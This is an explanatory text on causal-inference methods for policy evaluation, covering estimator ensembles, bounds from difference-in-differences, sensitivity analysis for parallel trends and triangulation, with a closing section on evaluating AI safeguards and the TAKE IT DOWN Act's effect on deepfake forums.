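An analyst who trusts none of her estimators can score them all on outcomes she already knows. With data from many states over many years, she hides the later outcomes of some untreated states and predicts them with each estimator. She then finds the weights that make the weighted combination of predictions, called an *ensemble*, most accurate, and uses the same weights to predict the treated state's counterfactual.

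Suppose two methods predict the hidden cigarette sales with typical errors of 6 and 4 packs, and their errors have a correlation of 0.25. The covariance is 0.25 × 6 × 4 = 6, and the best weight on the first method is

(4² − 6) / (6² + 4² − 2 × 6) = 10/40 = 0.25.

The combination has a typical error of about 3.7 packs, slightly smaller than that of either method alone. The less accurate method still gets some weight because its errors partly cancel the other's.

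An estimate's error is the error in predicting what would have happened to the treated state without the treatment, so an estimator that predicts well should have low bias. But the analyst measures accuracy on untreated states, and that accuracy carries over if the treated state is like a random draw from the same collection. A state that passes a tobacco law because attitudes to smoking are already changing there is not like a random draw, so the accuracy measured on other states may not carry over to it.

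The filter example shows how badly this can fail. Suppose the analyst trains an ensemble on the unfiltered accounts. The post-only comparison predicts a second-quarter rate of 24 for every account. Difference-in-differences predicts each account's first-quarter rate minus 6. The best mix of the two puts 40 percent of the weight on the first and 60 percent on the second, so for an account with a first-quarter rate of x it predicts

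0.4 × 24 + 0.6 × (x − 6) = 6 + 0.6x.

This is exactly the line that lagged-outcome adjustment uses. The ensemble predicts 36 for the filtered service and estimates an effect of −6.

The ensemble therefore shares that method's weakness. If the two companies have different kinds of customers and the true effect is −14, the ensemble is wrong by 8, even though it predicts unfiltered accounts as well as any straight line can.

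Records from thirty other unfiltered services would be more useful than records from more accounts, because the analyst could test predictions on the same kind of unit that received the treatment. She could hide each service's second quarter in turn, predict it, and see how much of the gap between services usually persists. She would still have to ask why this service added a filter when the other thirty did not.

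### Adjusting an estimate by a failed check

A placebo estimate, which should be zero, can also help set a weight. *Integrating Diagnostic Checks into Estimation* (2026) proposes subtracting a multiple of the placebo estimate from the main estimate instead of using it as a pass-or-fail test. Of all such adjustments, the one it proposes has the smallest worst-case mean squared error for any given limit on small violations of the assumptions.

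The consequences depend on why the check isn't zero. Suppose the data cover the baseline, one period before it and one after it, with equal and independent noise in each. The main estimate is the gap between the groups after treatment minus the baseline gap, and the check is the earlier gap minus the baseline gap, so both contain the same baseline noise. If parallel trends holds, subtracting half of the check from the main estimate minimises the variance. This is the same as using the average of the two pre-treatment periods as the baseline, and it cuts the variance by a quarter.

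Now suppose the groups drift apart by 2 each period and the treatment does nothing. The gaps are −2, 0 and 2. The main estimate is 2 and the check is −2, so subtracting half of the check gives 3, which is even further from the true effect of zero. An analyst who believed in a steady drift would add the whole check and correctly get zero. The optimality result still holds, because it concerns the worst case over all small violations, and a steady drift is only one of them. But an analyst with a specific reason to suspect drift should not use a weight designed to remove noise.

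### Why precision is a poor guide to weight

Weights can also come from outside the data at hand. Reviewers who combine studies of the same intervention commonly weight each by its precision, 1/s², where s is its standard error. If every study is unbiased and their errors are independent, no other weighted average has a smaller variance. But a large study usually has a small standard error, so it gets a large weight even if it is biased.

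Suppose a trial of the filter on a few accounts gives an estimate of −14 with a standard error of 8, and a large independent comparison of services gives −10 with a standard error of 2. The comparison gets 16 times the weight of the trial, so the combined estimate is −10.2, with a standard error of 1.9. If the comparison has a bias of 10, the combined estimate has a bias of 9.4, and its mean squared error is about 92, compared with 64 for the trial alone.

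Lin, Bickel and Ding (2026), in *Introducing the b-value*, show that as the bias grows, the error of precision weighting grows without limit, while the error of soft thresholding stays bounded. They suggest stating how large the bias would have to be to overturn a conclusion. In this example, the precision-weighted effect remains statistically significant unless the bias of the comparison could exceed about 7.5, three-quarters of the effect estimated from that comparison. Lin, Bickel and Ding prefer the soft-thresholding version of the calculation, which still needs one unbiased estimate.

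Some reviewers respond to bias by scoring designs or excluding the weaker ones. Checklists such as ROBINS-I and GRADE help them rate the risk of bias, but often without estimating its size or direction. Turning a rating into a fixed weight also ignores how noisy each study is. If difference-in-differences scores 3 and before-after scores 1, a difference-in-differences study of ten sites gets three times the weight of a before-after study of a thousand. Low weights don't remove bias either, because enough before-after studies with a score of 1 will together outweigh all the other studies.

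### Design bias as extra variance

The researchers who compared designs across 49 ecological datasets propose weights that allow for both problems. Their model treats design bias as a further source of variance, with a standard deviation σ that depends on the design. If the errors are independent, each study's weight is then proportional to

1 / (σ² + s²).

Their ecological estimates of σ, on a logarithmic scale, are 0.645 for before-after studies and 0.017 for difference-in-differences studies. A before-after study might have a standard error of 0.05, and a difference-in-differences study a standard error of 0.20.

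| Weighting | Before-after study | Difference-in-differences study |
|---|---|---|
| Precision only | 94% | 6% |
| Precision and design bias | 9% | 91% |
| The same, with standard errors multiplied by 1.8 | 23% | 77% |

A larger sample hardly helps the before-after study, because its total variance can't fall below 0.645², or about 0.42. The last row applies the model's correction for non-randomised data.

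This is a clear improvement on precision weights, but it assumes that a design's biases average zero. Suppose a reviewer adds 49 more before-after studies like the first. Together the 50 get 83 percent of the weight, and the combined estimate has a standard error of 0.08, because the model treats their biases as independent errors that mostly cancel. If all 50 evaluate programmes that enrol people at a low point, their biases have the same sign. An average bias of 0.5 would put the combined estimate off by 0.41, five times its stated standard error.

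The weights are also sensitive to small differences in σ that the ecological data cannot establish. If the four filter estimates came from so many conversations that sampling error was negligible, and their biases were treated as independent, the published σ values would give difference-in-differences 87 percent of the weight. That share would fall to 69 percent if the σ for difference-in-differences were 0.029, the value from the randomised datasets, and to 44 percent if it were 0.049, the same as for lagged-outcome adjustment.

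The estimates also give direct evidence that these values don't fit the filter. On the log scale, difference-in-differences estimates an effect of −0.29 and the post-only comparison +0.22. If the biases were as small as the ecological figures imply, the two would typically differ by about 0.09, but they differ by 0.51. An analyst who used the borrowed weights would report that the filter cut harmful outputs by 23 percent, with a standard error of little more than one percentage point, even though her four estimates range from a 40 percent reduction to a 25 percent increase.

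## Reporting a range of estimates

An analyst who cannot justify weights for averaging her estimates can report the lowest and the highest instead. Reporting this range still implies that the true effect lies within it, which requires its own assumption. If the two estimates come from difference-in-differences and lagged-outcome adjustment, it is enough for either method's assumption to be true.

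### When two estimates bound the effect

Economists already had a rule for which of these two estimates would be higher in linear models. Ding and Li prove the rule without assuming a linear model, under two conditions that an analyst can check in the data. Let B be a unit's outcome before the intervention and A its outcome afterwards.

1. *Stationarity.* Among untreated units, the average of A rises by less than 1 for each increase of 1 in B. In symbols, ∂E[A | B = y, untreated] / ∂y < 1 for every y. Untreated units that start far apart therefore end up closer together on average.
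2. *Stochastic monotonicity.* One group starts lower across the whole distribution. The treated group is the lower one if P(B ≤ y | treated) ≥ P(B ≤ y | comparison) for every y.

If the treated group starts lower, the difference-in-differences estimate is at least as high as the lagged-outcome estimate. If it starts higher, the order reverses.

To see why, let Δ(y) be the average change among untreated units that started at y. Difference-in-differences assumes that, without treatment, the treated group would have changed by the average of Δ over the comparison group's starting values. Lagged-outcome adjustment uses the average of Δ over the treated group's starting values instead. Under the first condition, Δ falls as y rises, so units that start low gain more or lose less. If the treated group starts lower than the comparison group, lagged-outcome adjustment therefore gives a higher predicted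 outcome without treatment, and so a lower estimated effect.

If parallel trends or ignorability given past outcomes holds, one of the two estimates is right apart from sampling error, so the effect lies within the range they span. This is true even without Ding and Li's theorem, which adds the direction of the error when an analyst relies on the wrong assumption. If the treated group starts lower and ignorability holds, an analyst who relies on parallel trends will overstate the effect. The pair is most useful when both estimates have the same sign. In New Jersey both are positive, so anyone who accepts either assumption should conclude that the effect on employment was positive, sampling error aside.

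If both assumptions are false, the effect can lie between the two estimates, above both or below both. In LaLonde's job-training data, the trial's result fell outside the range between the two estimates in three of four comparisons.

### Crashes on Pennsylvania roads

Ding and Li's crash counts for 2008 and 2012 are detailed enough to check the conditions by hand. Engineers installed rumble strips on 331 stretches of road between those years. The researchers matched these with 1,655 untreated stretches that were similar in past crashes, traffic and other features. The averages below are calculated from the published counts, with "three or more crashes" counted as exactly three.

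| Crashes in 2008 | Untreated stretches | Their average crashes in 2012 | Treated stretches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,102 | 0.368 | 232 |
| 1 | 385 | 0.571 | 69 |
| 2 | 115 | 0.670 | 21 |
| 3 or more | 53 | 0.660 | 9 |
| All | 1,655 | 0.446 | 331 |

The first condition holds because each additional crash in 2008 is associated with at most 0.203 more crashes in 2012. The second holds because the treated stretches had fewer crashes in 2008 across the whole distribution. No crashes occurred on 70.1 percent of treated stretches, against 66.6 percent of untreated ones. The shares with at most one crash were 90.9 and 89.8 percent, and the shares with at most two were 97.3 and 96.8 percent. Difference-in-differences should therefore give the higher estimate.

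The treated stretches averaged 0.417 crashes each in 2008 and 0.350 in 2012, when they had 116 in total. The untreated average fell from 0.468 to 0.446 over the same period. Under parallel trends, the treated stretches would have averaged 0.417 − 0.022 = 0.395 in 2012 without the strips. Under ignorability, they would have averaged 0.438, which is the mean of the third column weighted by the numbers of treated stretches. The estimated effects are therefore −0.045 and, before rounding, −0.087 crashes per stretch. These equal 45 and 87 fewer crashes a year per 1,000 stretches, or reductions of 11 and 20 percent.

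Ding and Li compared the methods using ratios of crash rates and found no statistically significant difference between them. Sampling error also makes the effect of the strips uncertain. If each stretch counts as an independent observation, the table implies standard errors of roughly 0.054 for difference-in-differences and 0.039 for lagged-outcome adjustment, which give 95 percent intervals of −0.151 to +0.061 and −0.165 to −0.010. The range from −0.087 to −0.045 reflects only the disagreement between the assumptions. An analyst who also allows for sampling error should report −0.165 to +0.061, which includes zero.

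### Relaxing an assumption by degrees

The parallel trends assumption is rarely exactly true, but it may be nearly true. An analyst who assumes only that the trends are nearly parallel can use *partial identification*, which derives a range for the effect from weak assumptions instead of a single value from strong ones.

In *How Do Right-to-Carry Laws Affect Crime Rates?*, Manski and Pepper (2018) take this approach to American laws that let people carry concealed handguns. Dozens of studies had failed to produce a consensus on the laws' effects. Manski and Pepper compare Virginia, Maryland and Illinois under bounded-variation assumptions, which limit how much crime without the law could have varied across years or states, rather than assuming it would have been equal.

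The filter example shows how such limits work. The filtered service's rate fell from 50 to 30, and the unfiltered service's rate fell from 30 to 24. N is the rate the filtered service would have had without the filter. The limits in the table are invented.

| What the analyst limits | Limit | Possible N | Range for the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the filtered service's untreated rate | 10 | 40 to 60 | −30 to −10 |
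| Untreated gap between the services in the second quarter | 18 | 6 to 42 | −12 to +24 |
| Difference between the services' untreated changes | 8 | 36 to 52 | −22 to −6 |

With each limit set to zero, the three rows give the before-after estimator, the post-only comparison and difference-in-differences. If an analyst accepts all three limits, N must lie between 40 and 42, which puts the effect between −12 and −10.

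That range is narrower than the evidence justifies. If the analyst had chosen 15 instead of 18 for the second limit, N could be at most 39 and no value would satisfy all three limits, so at least one of them would be false. When several weak assumptions produce a very narrow range, they may be close to contradicting one another.

The analyst can also report a *breakdown value*, the departure at which a conclusion changes, without choosing a limit. If the services' untreated changes could have differed by up to L, the effect is between −14 − L and −14 + L. This whole range is negative as long as L is below 14, so the breakdown value is 14 for the claim that the filter reduced harmful outputs. It is only 4 for the claim that the filter prevented at least 10 harmful outputs per 10,000 conversations. A departure of 14 would mean that, without the filter, harmful outputs would have fallen by 20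 per 10,000 conversations on the filtered service and by 6 on the other. Readers who find that far-fetched can accept the first claim and still doubt the second.

### Limits taken from earlier periods

Manski and Pepper based some of their limits on how far parallel trends had failed before the law. *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends* (Rambachan and Roth, 2022) turns this into a general method and adds confidence intervals that allow for noise in both the estimated effect and the earlier departures from parallel trends. Manski and Pepper did not need such intervals because they had the crime figures for the whole population.

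Let δ be the part of the gap between the groups that comes from different untreated trends, measured from the baseline period. The main restriction is

|δₜ₊₁ − δₜ| ≤ M̄ × (largest change in δ between consecutive earlier periods)

for every period t from the baseline onwards. M̄ = 0 means parallel trends. M̄ = 1 means that the groups could have drifted apart after the intervention as fast as in the worst period before it, but no faster. Suppose the gap between the two chat services had moved by 3, 5 and 2 in the three quarters before the baseline. Ignoring sampling error, M̄ = 1 gives a range of −19 to −9, and the breakdown value for a reduction is 14/5, or 2.8.

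Rambachan and Roth apply this to France's July 2009 cut in value-added tax on sit-down restaurants, from 19.6 to 5.5 percent. An earlier study had compared restaurants' profits with those of other service firms and found a large gain. The groups had already diverged between 2006 and 2007, and a test of earlier trends rejects parallel trends (p < 0.01), so an analyst who relied on that test would have discarded the study. With M̄ = 1, however, the interval for the effect on log profits in 2009 is 0.07 to 0.31, an increase of about 7 to 36 percent. The breakdown value is around 2.

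A breakdown value of 2 is less reassuring here than it may seem, because the deep recession of 2009 may have affected restaurants differently from other firms. The estimate of the average effect over the four years after the tax cut is much less robust. Its interval includes zero even at M̄ = 1, because the groups could have drifted further apart each year.

HonestDiD, the software that accompanies the method, has a worked example on Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people with low incomes. For 2014, it compares the share of low-income childless adults with health insurance in states that expanded Medicaid that year with the share in states that had not.

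| M̄ | 95 percent interval, percentage points |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | +2.4 to +6.7 |
| 1 | +1.7 to +7.2 |
| 1.5 | +0.9 to +8.0 |
| 2 | −0.1 to +8.8 |

The analyst finds the breakdown value by raising M̄ until the interval reaches zero, which happens here just below 2. Other findings are much more fragile. In *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026), the estimated effect on daily Reddit comments stops being statistically significant once M̄ exceeds 0.30, so a departure from parallel trends about a third as large as the worst one before treatment would be enough to make it insignificant.

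If a suspected confounder builds up gradually, the limit should apply to changes in the slope of δ rather than to the size of past departures. Rambachan and Roth's second restriction does this by letting the slope change by at most M from one period to the next. With M = 0, the earlier divergence continues in a straight line, and larger values allow it to curve.

This restriction can reverse a conclusion. Rambachan and Roth reanalyse a study of state laws that required school districts to bargain with teachers' unions, and look at the adult employment of former pupils 15 years after a law. The ordinary estimate for women is negative and statistically significant, but women's employment in those states was already falling relative to other states. Allowing for a straight-line divergence makes the interval for women entirely positive, while the one for men stays negative. Both intervals include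 zero by the time M reaches about 0.01.

To judge whether 0.01 is large, Rambachan and Roth translate it into teaching quality. Another study found that a one-standard-deviation improvement in a teacher's measured effectiveness raises adult employment by 0.4 percentage points. The slope would therefore have to change between consecutive cohorts by the equivalent of a fortieth of a standard deviation of teacher effectiveness. Because that change is small, neither the loss for men nor the gain for women looks secure. This translation is probably the most useful step in the analysis, because few readers could judge a value of M on its own.

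The analyst can tailor the restrictions to what she knows about the case. For job training, Rambachan and Roth suggest specifying the direction of the bias before and after enrolment, and bounding the rebound in earnings relative to the earlier dip.

M̄ is easier to interpret but depends on a single number, the largest earlier departure. If only two or three calm periods precede the intervention, that number is small and the result looks robust without good reason. *Beyond Pretrends* (2026) notes that an analyst could use the average earlier departure or another summary instead. In the filter example the average is 3.3, which would narrow the range at M̄ = 1 to between −17.3 and −10.7. The filter would then appear to clear the threshold of 10, although only the choice of summary has changed.

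Pooling can also hide earlier departures. *Trading Scope for Credibility in Difference-in-Differences* (2026) describes a pooled effect of +6.7 log points (about 7 percent) with a breakdown value of 1.2. The paper calls this robustness "an artifact of aggregation" because examining the cohorts separately gives an effect near zero. Under the smoothness restriction, the same data give an interval too wide to be informative. An analyst should therefore examine the cohorts separately before quoting a breakdown value for the pooled estimate.

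### What agreement between methods is worth

When several estimators give similar answers, the range is narrow. How strongly this agreement supports the result depends on whether the methods could all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose a programme has no effect, and each of two methods has a 20 percent chance of wrongly indicating a benefit. Both will do so 4 percent of the time if their errors are unrelated, but 20 percent of the time if a single flaw in the data causes both errors.

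The two bracketed estimators can agree almost automatically. When the analyst fits the line to the comparison group, the estimates differ by (1 − b) times the initial gap, and neither b nor the gap depends on what happened to the treated group after the intervention. On the Elbe, the estimates agreed simply because b was almost exactly 1.

Epidemiologists use *triangulation* for a more demanding kind of agreement. *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology* (Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith, 2017) defines it as combining results from approaches whose main sources of bias differ and are largely unrelated. The approaches must address the same causal question, and researchers should state the expected direction of each bias. Ideally, some of the biases run in opposite directions.

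They explicitly exclude applying several statistical methods to one dataset, and they name difference-in-differences and matching as examples. Methods applied to the same data share its measurement errors and poorly measured confounders, so when their results agree, they are likely to be wrong in the same way. The exclusion is slightly too sweeping, because difference-in-differences removes lasting unmeasured differences that matching on recorded characteristics does not, but it is the right default when an analyst has only one dataset.

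Two comparison groups can introduce opposite biases when a study asks patients with bowel cancer about their exposure to a suspected cause and compares their answers with those of other people. If the comparison group comes from the general population, the patients may over-report their exposure, which exaggerates the effect. If the comparison group has other cancers, its members are likely to over-report too, but the suspected cause may have contributed to their illnesses, which would make the effect look smaller. If both comparisons show a similar association, neither bias is a convincing explanation for it.

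Two wrong estimates can also bound the true effect if their biases run in opposite directions. In the invented job-training example where both assumptions were false, the estimates of $4,000 and zero lay on either side of the true $1,000. An analyst who understood how people came to enrol could have predicted that difference-in-differences would be too high and lagged-outcome adjustment too low. She would need good evidence for the direction of each bias, though, because both estimates can err the same way, as they did for the women in LaLonde's data, where both were too high.

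Lawlor and colleagues illustrate triangulation by comparing three kinds of study of blood pressure and heart disease. Each estimates the effect of having a systolic pressure (the higher number in a reading) that is 10 mmHg lower.

| Approach | Size of the reduction in heart disease | Average time with lower pressure | Expected bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited genetic variants | Largest | 54.9 years | Little or none |
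| Long-term observational studies | Intermediate | 13.2 years | Exaggerates the benefit |
| Trials of blood-pressure drugs | Smallest | 4.6 years | Exaggerates the benefit |

The genetic studies found the largest benefit, but they should have found the smallest if bias explained the differences. Length of exposure is a better explanation, since people who inherit lower blood pressure have it all their lives. The results from all three approaches thus indicate that lower blood pressure prevents heart disease, but each approach estimates the effect of a different length of exposure.

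The explanation would be stronger if the researchers had predicted the order before seeing the results. *A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* describes triangulation as mainly prospective, meaning that researchers choose complementary approaches in advance, carry them out together and interpret the results jointly.

### Acting on a range

Some decisions can be made with a range of estimates, though officials often object that the range is too wide. Suppose a state is considering rumble strips for another 1,000 similar stretches of road, and the estimates of 45 and 87 prevented crashes a year are the only possibilities. If the yearly cost of the strips equals the value of preventing 30 crashes, the state should install them whichever assumption is true. If the cost equals the value of preventing 100 crashes, it should not. Settling the dispute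 between parallel trends and ignorability would not change the decision in either case.

The dispute matters if the cost falls inside the range of estimates. The next table sets the cost at 60 crashes and gives net benefit in crashes prevented, assuming that all stretches benefit equally. Regret is how far a choice's net benefit falls short of the best the state could have achieved had it known the true effect.

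| Option | Net benefit if strips prevent 45 | Net benefit if strips prevent 87 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install on all 1,000 | −15 | +27 | 15 |
| Install on 500 | −7.5 | +13.5 | 13.5 |
| Install on none | 0 | 0 | 27 |

An official willing to use probabilities can maximise expected value. If q is her probability that parallel trends is the true assumption, the strips prevent 45q + 87(1 − q) crashes on average. This exceeds 60 if q is below about 0.64, so she should install them everywhere unless she is fairly confident in parallel trends. Kwon and Roth (2024), in *(Empirical) Bayes Approaches to Parallel Trends*, propose assigning probabilities to different departures from parallel trends instead of setting fixed limits on them.

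An official who has no basis for probabilities can minimise her largest possible regret. Of the three options, she should then choose to install strips on half the stretches. If she can treat any number of stretches, the best number is about 643, where the regret is 9.6 at either end of the range. If she must treat all the stretches or none, she should treat them all, because the cost of 60 is below the midpoint of the range, 66.

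Minimax regret depends only on the two ends of the range. When the analyst allows for sampling error, the strips might prevent as many as 165 crashes or cause as many as 61. The midpoint falls to 52, so under the same all-or-nothing rule the official should now install none. An official who gives the two assumptions equal probability still expects the strips to prevent 66 crashes and should install them. Hardly anyone would think the strips are likely to cause 61 crashes, but that possibility is enough to change the minimax-regret choice. Minimax regret therefore works best when both ends of the range are realistic.

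For the same reason, an analyst should not widen a range just to look cautious. The four estimates of the filter's effect run from −20 to +6 harmful outputs per 10,000 conversations, but +6 is right only if the whole initial gap between the services would have vanished within a quarter. If the companies' records show that the gap came from lasting differences between their customers, she can drop that estimate and report −20 to −6. If one of the remaining assumptions is true, the filter helped, but it may not have prevented the 10 harmful outputs needed to justify its cost.

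A partial measure can also produce better evidence. If the state installs strips on 500 of the 1,000 stretches, chosen by lottery, the other 500 become a randomised control group.

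## Evaluating AI safety measures that cannot be randomised

Many AI safeguards can be assigned by a lottery like the one for rumble strips. A company that runs a chat service can randomise which accounts get a new filter, which model version answers a request, or which warning a user sees. Nobody can randomise a national law, a practice that every developer adopts in the same month, or protection against a disaster that has never happened. Evaluators of those measures have to rely on quasi-experiments, and several features of AI make the identifying assumptions harder to defend.

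### Testing one model with and without its safeguard

Unlike with patients or workers, an analyst can observe both potential outcomes for a model by sending it the same request with the filter on and with it off. The analyst therefore needs no comparison group and no assumption about trends. Models often answer the same request differently each time, but repeating each request averages out that variation.

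Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that developers should publish safety results from both before and after safeguards are applied, because either result alone can mislead. Suppose two models each answer 4 percent of a set of dangerous requests with their safeguards on. With the safeguards off, model A answers 5 percent and model B answers 60 percent. Model A's safeguard makes almost no difference because the model rarely answers these requests anyway. Model B's safeguard prevents most of the dangerous answers, so anyone who bypassed it would have a far more dangerous tool. A report that gave only the 4 percent would make the two models look alike. Bowen and colleagues examined leading developers' safety disclosures and found that companies rarely tested their models both with and without safeguards.

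Such a test measures the safeguard's effect on a fixed list of requests. Real users rephrase a request after a refusal, and some share tricks that work. A company can include those reactions by randomising accounts and following them for several weeks, but the trial will still miss users who leave for a competitor and provide little evidence about harms too rare to occur among those accounts.

### A trial overtaken by new models

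Trials of how AI changes what people can do are also feasible, but slow. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an account by someone who helped run a trial of AI assistance in laboratory biology. The trial randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone while they attempted basic laboratory tasks for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. AI seemed to help with individual steps, but had no statistically significant effect on completing the three core tasks together. This surprised most of the experts who had forecast the result.

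The difference between the groups in the trial is the most that a safeguard could have achieved for these people and these models, because a safeguard that blocked all such help would leave novices in the same position as the internet-only group. Because of sampling error, this maximum may not be zero.

The trial took a team of four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and developers released four new frontier models while it was running. Anyone who applies its result to a newer model is therefore extrapolating and needs an untestable assumption, as quasi-experiments do. One such assumption is that a given gain on biology benchmarks always brings the same gain in the laboratory. Benchmark gains are a weak guide to laboratory gains, however, because models had already outscored specialists on such benchmarks before the trial found no significant overall effect. The relationship may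 also change as people learn to use the tools. Forty percent of participants never uploaded an image, although doing so might have helped them troubleshoot their experiments.

The account proposes running a large trial about twice a year and using its results to check the quicker tests that developers run on each new model. This is sensible if a company can tighten its safeguards after a release, but it fails for a model that anyone can download and keep.

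*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who had run or were running studies of this kind. The 16 studies they discussed had a median of 110 participants, and all but one were randomised trials. Practitioners reported that models changed during a study, that people in control groups could use AI elsewhere, and that the ordinary alternative to the model under test kept improving. Freezing a version of the model for the length of the trial protects the comparison between the groups, but the result then applies to a version that the company may already have replaced. The practitioners also suggested phased rollouts and natural experiments, which again raise the problems of choosing an estimator.

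### How AI strains the assumptions

Before-after estimates are especially doubtful for AI harms, because at least three quantities are usually changing at once. The number of reported incidents is

amount of use × harm per use × share of harms that someone reports.

Suppose a law cuts harm per use by 20 percent. Over the same period, use grows by half and the share of harms reported rises from 10 to 15 percent. Reports then rise by a factor of 0.8 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 1.8, and a before-after analyst would conclude that the law had increased harm by 80 percent. Dividing reports by use would still leave an apparent increase of 20 percent.

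Companies also tend to change several things at once. In the filter example, the service's rate fell from 50 to 30 harmful outputs per 10,000 conversations. Suppose the service had also switched to a new model that day. If the new model would have produced a rate of 40 without the filter, the filter prevented 10 harmful outputs per 10,000 conversations, but if the rate would have been 65, it prevented 35. Data from a comparison service that kept its old model can't be used to distinguish these cases, and neither can a longer history, because both cover only old models. Testing the new model with the filter off would give some idea of which case is closer.

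Displacement affects the comparison group. Suppose that without the filter the two services would have had rates of 40 and 20 in the second quarter. The filter prevents 10 harmful outputs at the service that adopts it, but some refused users move to the other service and raise its rate from 20 to 24. The observed rates are 30 and 24, as in the original table.

| Quantity | Harmful outputs per 10,000 conversations |
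|---|---|
| True effect on the service with the filter | −10 |
| True effect on the other service | +4 |
| Sum of the effects on the two services | −6 |
| Difference-in-differences estimate | −14 |

Difference-in-differences treats the other service's small improvement as the normal trend, so it counts the displaced harm as an extra benefit of the filter. A safeguard therefore appears more effective when it displaces more harm. If the services are the same size, the estimate here is more than twice the combined reduction.

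State laws raise nearly the opposite problem. Paskov and colleagues mention New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53, which require developers to report publicly on their safety evaluations. A developer usually offers the same model in every state. If New York's law made the model safer, people in Ohio, which has no such law, would benefit just as much, and a comparison of the two states would find no effect. The comparison of New Jersey with Pennsylvania didn't have this problem because a restaurant employs people in one state.

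The laws also overlap in time. SB 53 has applied since January 2026. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's article *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). In a before-after study of the New York law, the large developers would therefore already be following a similar law during the baseline period. The study would estimate only what the RAISE Act added to SB 53, which may be very little even if the two laws together had a large effect.

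Comparing developers instead of states leaves very few units. If a law applied to one of six large developers, a permutation test could not give a p-value below 1/6, or about 0.17. If it applied to all six, only smaller or foreign companies would remain for comparison, and their models may improve at a different pace.

A disaster that is too rare to study in a randomised trial is also too rare to study in a quasi-experiment. If a rule halved an annual risk of 1 percent, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe would rise only from about 90 to 95 percent. Evaluators therefore have to use outcomes that occur more often, such as near misses or failed security tests, and assume that these rise and fall with the risk of catastrophe.

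### Deepfake forums and the TAKE IT DOWN Act

The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a US federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether real or AI-generated. It also requires platforms to remove such images on request. The House of Representatives passed the bill on 28 April 2025. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, closed down.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, study three sites that stayed open: 4chan and two they call Website A and Website B. They count weekly posts in forum categories devoted to deepfakes or other AI-generated material. For each category, they build a synthetic control from other pornographic categories on the same site. The data cover 48 weeks, 23 of them after the vote.

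The percentages in this table are calculated from the published category totals and show each rise or fall relative to the category's average weekly posts over the whole study.

| Category | Average gap after the vote, posts per week | Relative to average weekly posts | Rank in placebo test | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, fakes and deepfakes | +737 | +47% | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, AI-generated | +103 | +11% | 1 of 51 | 0.020 |
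| Website B, fakes | +17 | +8% | 23 of 43 | 0.535 |
| Website B, celebrities | −65 | −13% | 8 of 48 | 0.167 |
| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294 | +32% | 1 of 10 | 0.100 |

The number of newly active contributors also rose, by 111 a week on Website A and 11 a week in Website B's AI-generated category. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the vote and the closure did not suppress deepfake sharing and that activity moved to other sites.

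They count the 4chan result as significant because 0.100 is the smallest p-value that ten units can produce. That is generous, since one of the ten must rank first even if nothing happened. The other first-place rankings are harder to attribute to chance, so something probably changed on these sites during 2025, though the law may not have caused it.

#### What else happened that spring

| Date in 2025 | Event |
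|---|---|
| 16 March | UK deadline for sites to assess their risk of hosting illegal content |
| 14 to 25 April | 4chan goes offline after an incident |
| 23 April | CivitAI, a large site for AI image generation, changes its content policies |
| 28 April | The House passes the TAKE IT DOWN Act |
| 5 May | MrDeepfakes closes |
| 19 May | The Act becomes law |

The design cannot separate the effect of the vote from that of the closure because the counts are weekly and only about one observation falls between the two events. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro accept this and estimate the combined effect.

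How to interpret the combined effect depends on why MrDeepfakes closed. The site blamed a service provider that had permanently withdrawn its service. If the provider withdrew because of the bill, the closure was part of how the law worked, and the combined effect is the effect of the law. If it withdrew for some other reason, the closure is a separate event that confounds the estimate of the law's effect. Analysing forum posts cannot show why the provider withdrew, but its correspondence might.

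On Website A, deepfake posts began to rise above the synthetic control in mid-March, about six weeks before the vote. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro repeated the analysis with 16 March as the starting date. The average gap barely changed, at 763 posts a week, but the ratio of the squared error after the date to the squared error before it rose from 79 to 635. With the earlier date, the synthetic control no longer has to match the weeks in which the two series were separating. The higher ratio suggests that whatever caused the rise was already having an effect in March. The cause could have been anticipation, as the Senate had passed the bill in February, or the British deadline, or something unrelated to either.

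On 4chan, the outage ended three days before the vote. Posting was still recovering until about 19 May, so the first weeks of the estimated effect overlap with this recovery. The requests board was below its synthetic control before the outage and rose above it afterwards. Users may have returned to different boards at different speeds.

#### The assumption and its likely bias

The identifying assumption for Website B is that, without the vote and the closure, posts in the AI-generated category would have continued to move with a weighted mix of categories such as vintage, outdoor and amateur pornography. This is hard to accept for an AI category in 2025, because better and cheaper image generators increase the supply of AI-generated posts but not of vintage ones. The synthetic control cannot reproduce that growth unless some other category happened to grow at the same rate. The site had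 also introduced the "AI-generated" tag only recently, and posts under a new tag can increase because more uploaders discover it.

The timing somewhat supports this worry. Posts in the category fell slightly until mid-June and then rose sharply until mid-July. A user who lost access to MrDeepfakes on 5 May had no obvious reason to wait six weeks before posting elsewhere.

Two other problems probably push the estimate in the same direction. Uploaders choose their own tags on Website B, so some may have switched from "celebrities" to "AI-generated", a possibility Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro mention. If the fall of 65 posts a week under "celebrities" consisted entirely of relabelled posts, it would account for almost two-thirds of the rise of 103, though the fall may be noise. The Act also covers real images, and the comparison categories include "voyeur" and "upskirt". If the law deterred people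 from posting in those categories, the synthetic control would be too low and the rise in AI-generated posts would look too large.

Former MrDeepfakes users may also have posted in ordinary categories, which would raise the synthetic control and bias the estimate downward. This bias seems unlikely to outweigh the upward bias from the growth of AI tools, so +103 is probably too high an estimate of the law's effect on Website B.

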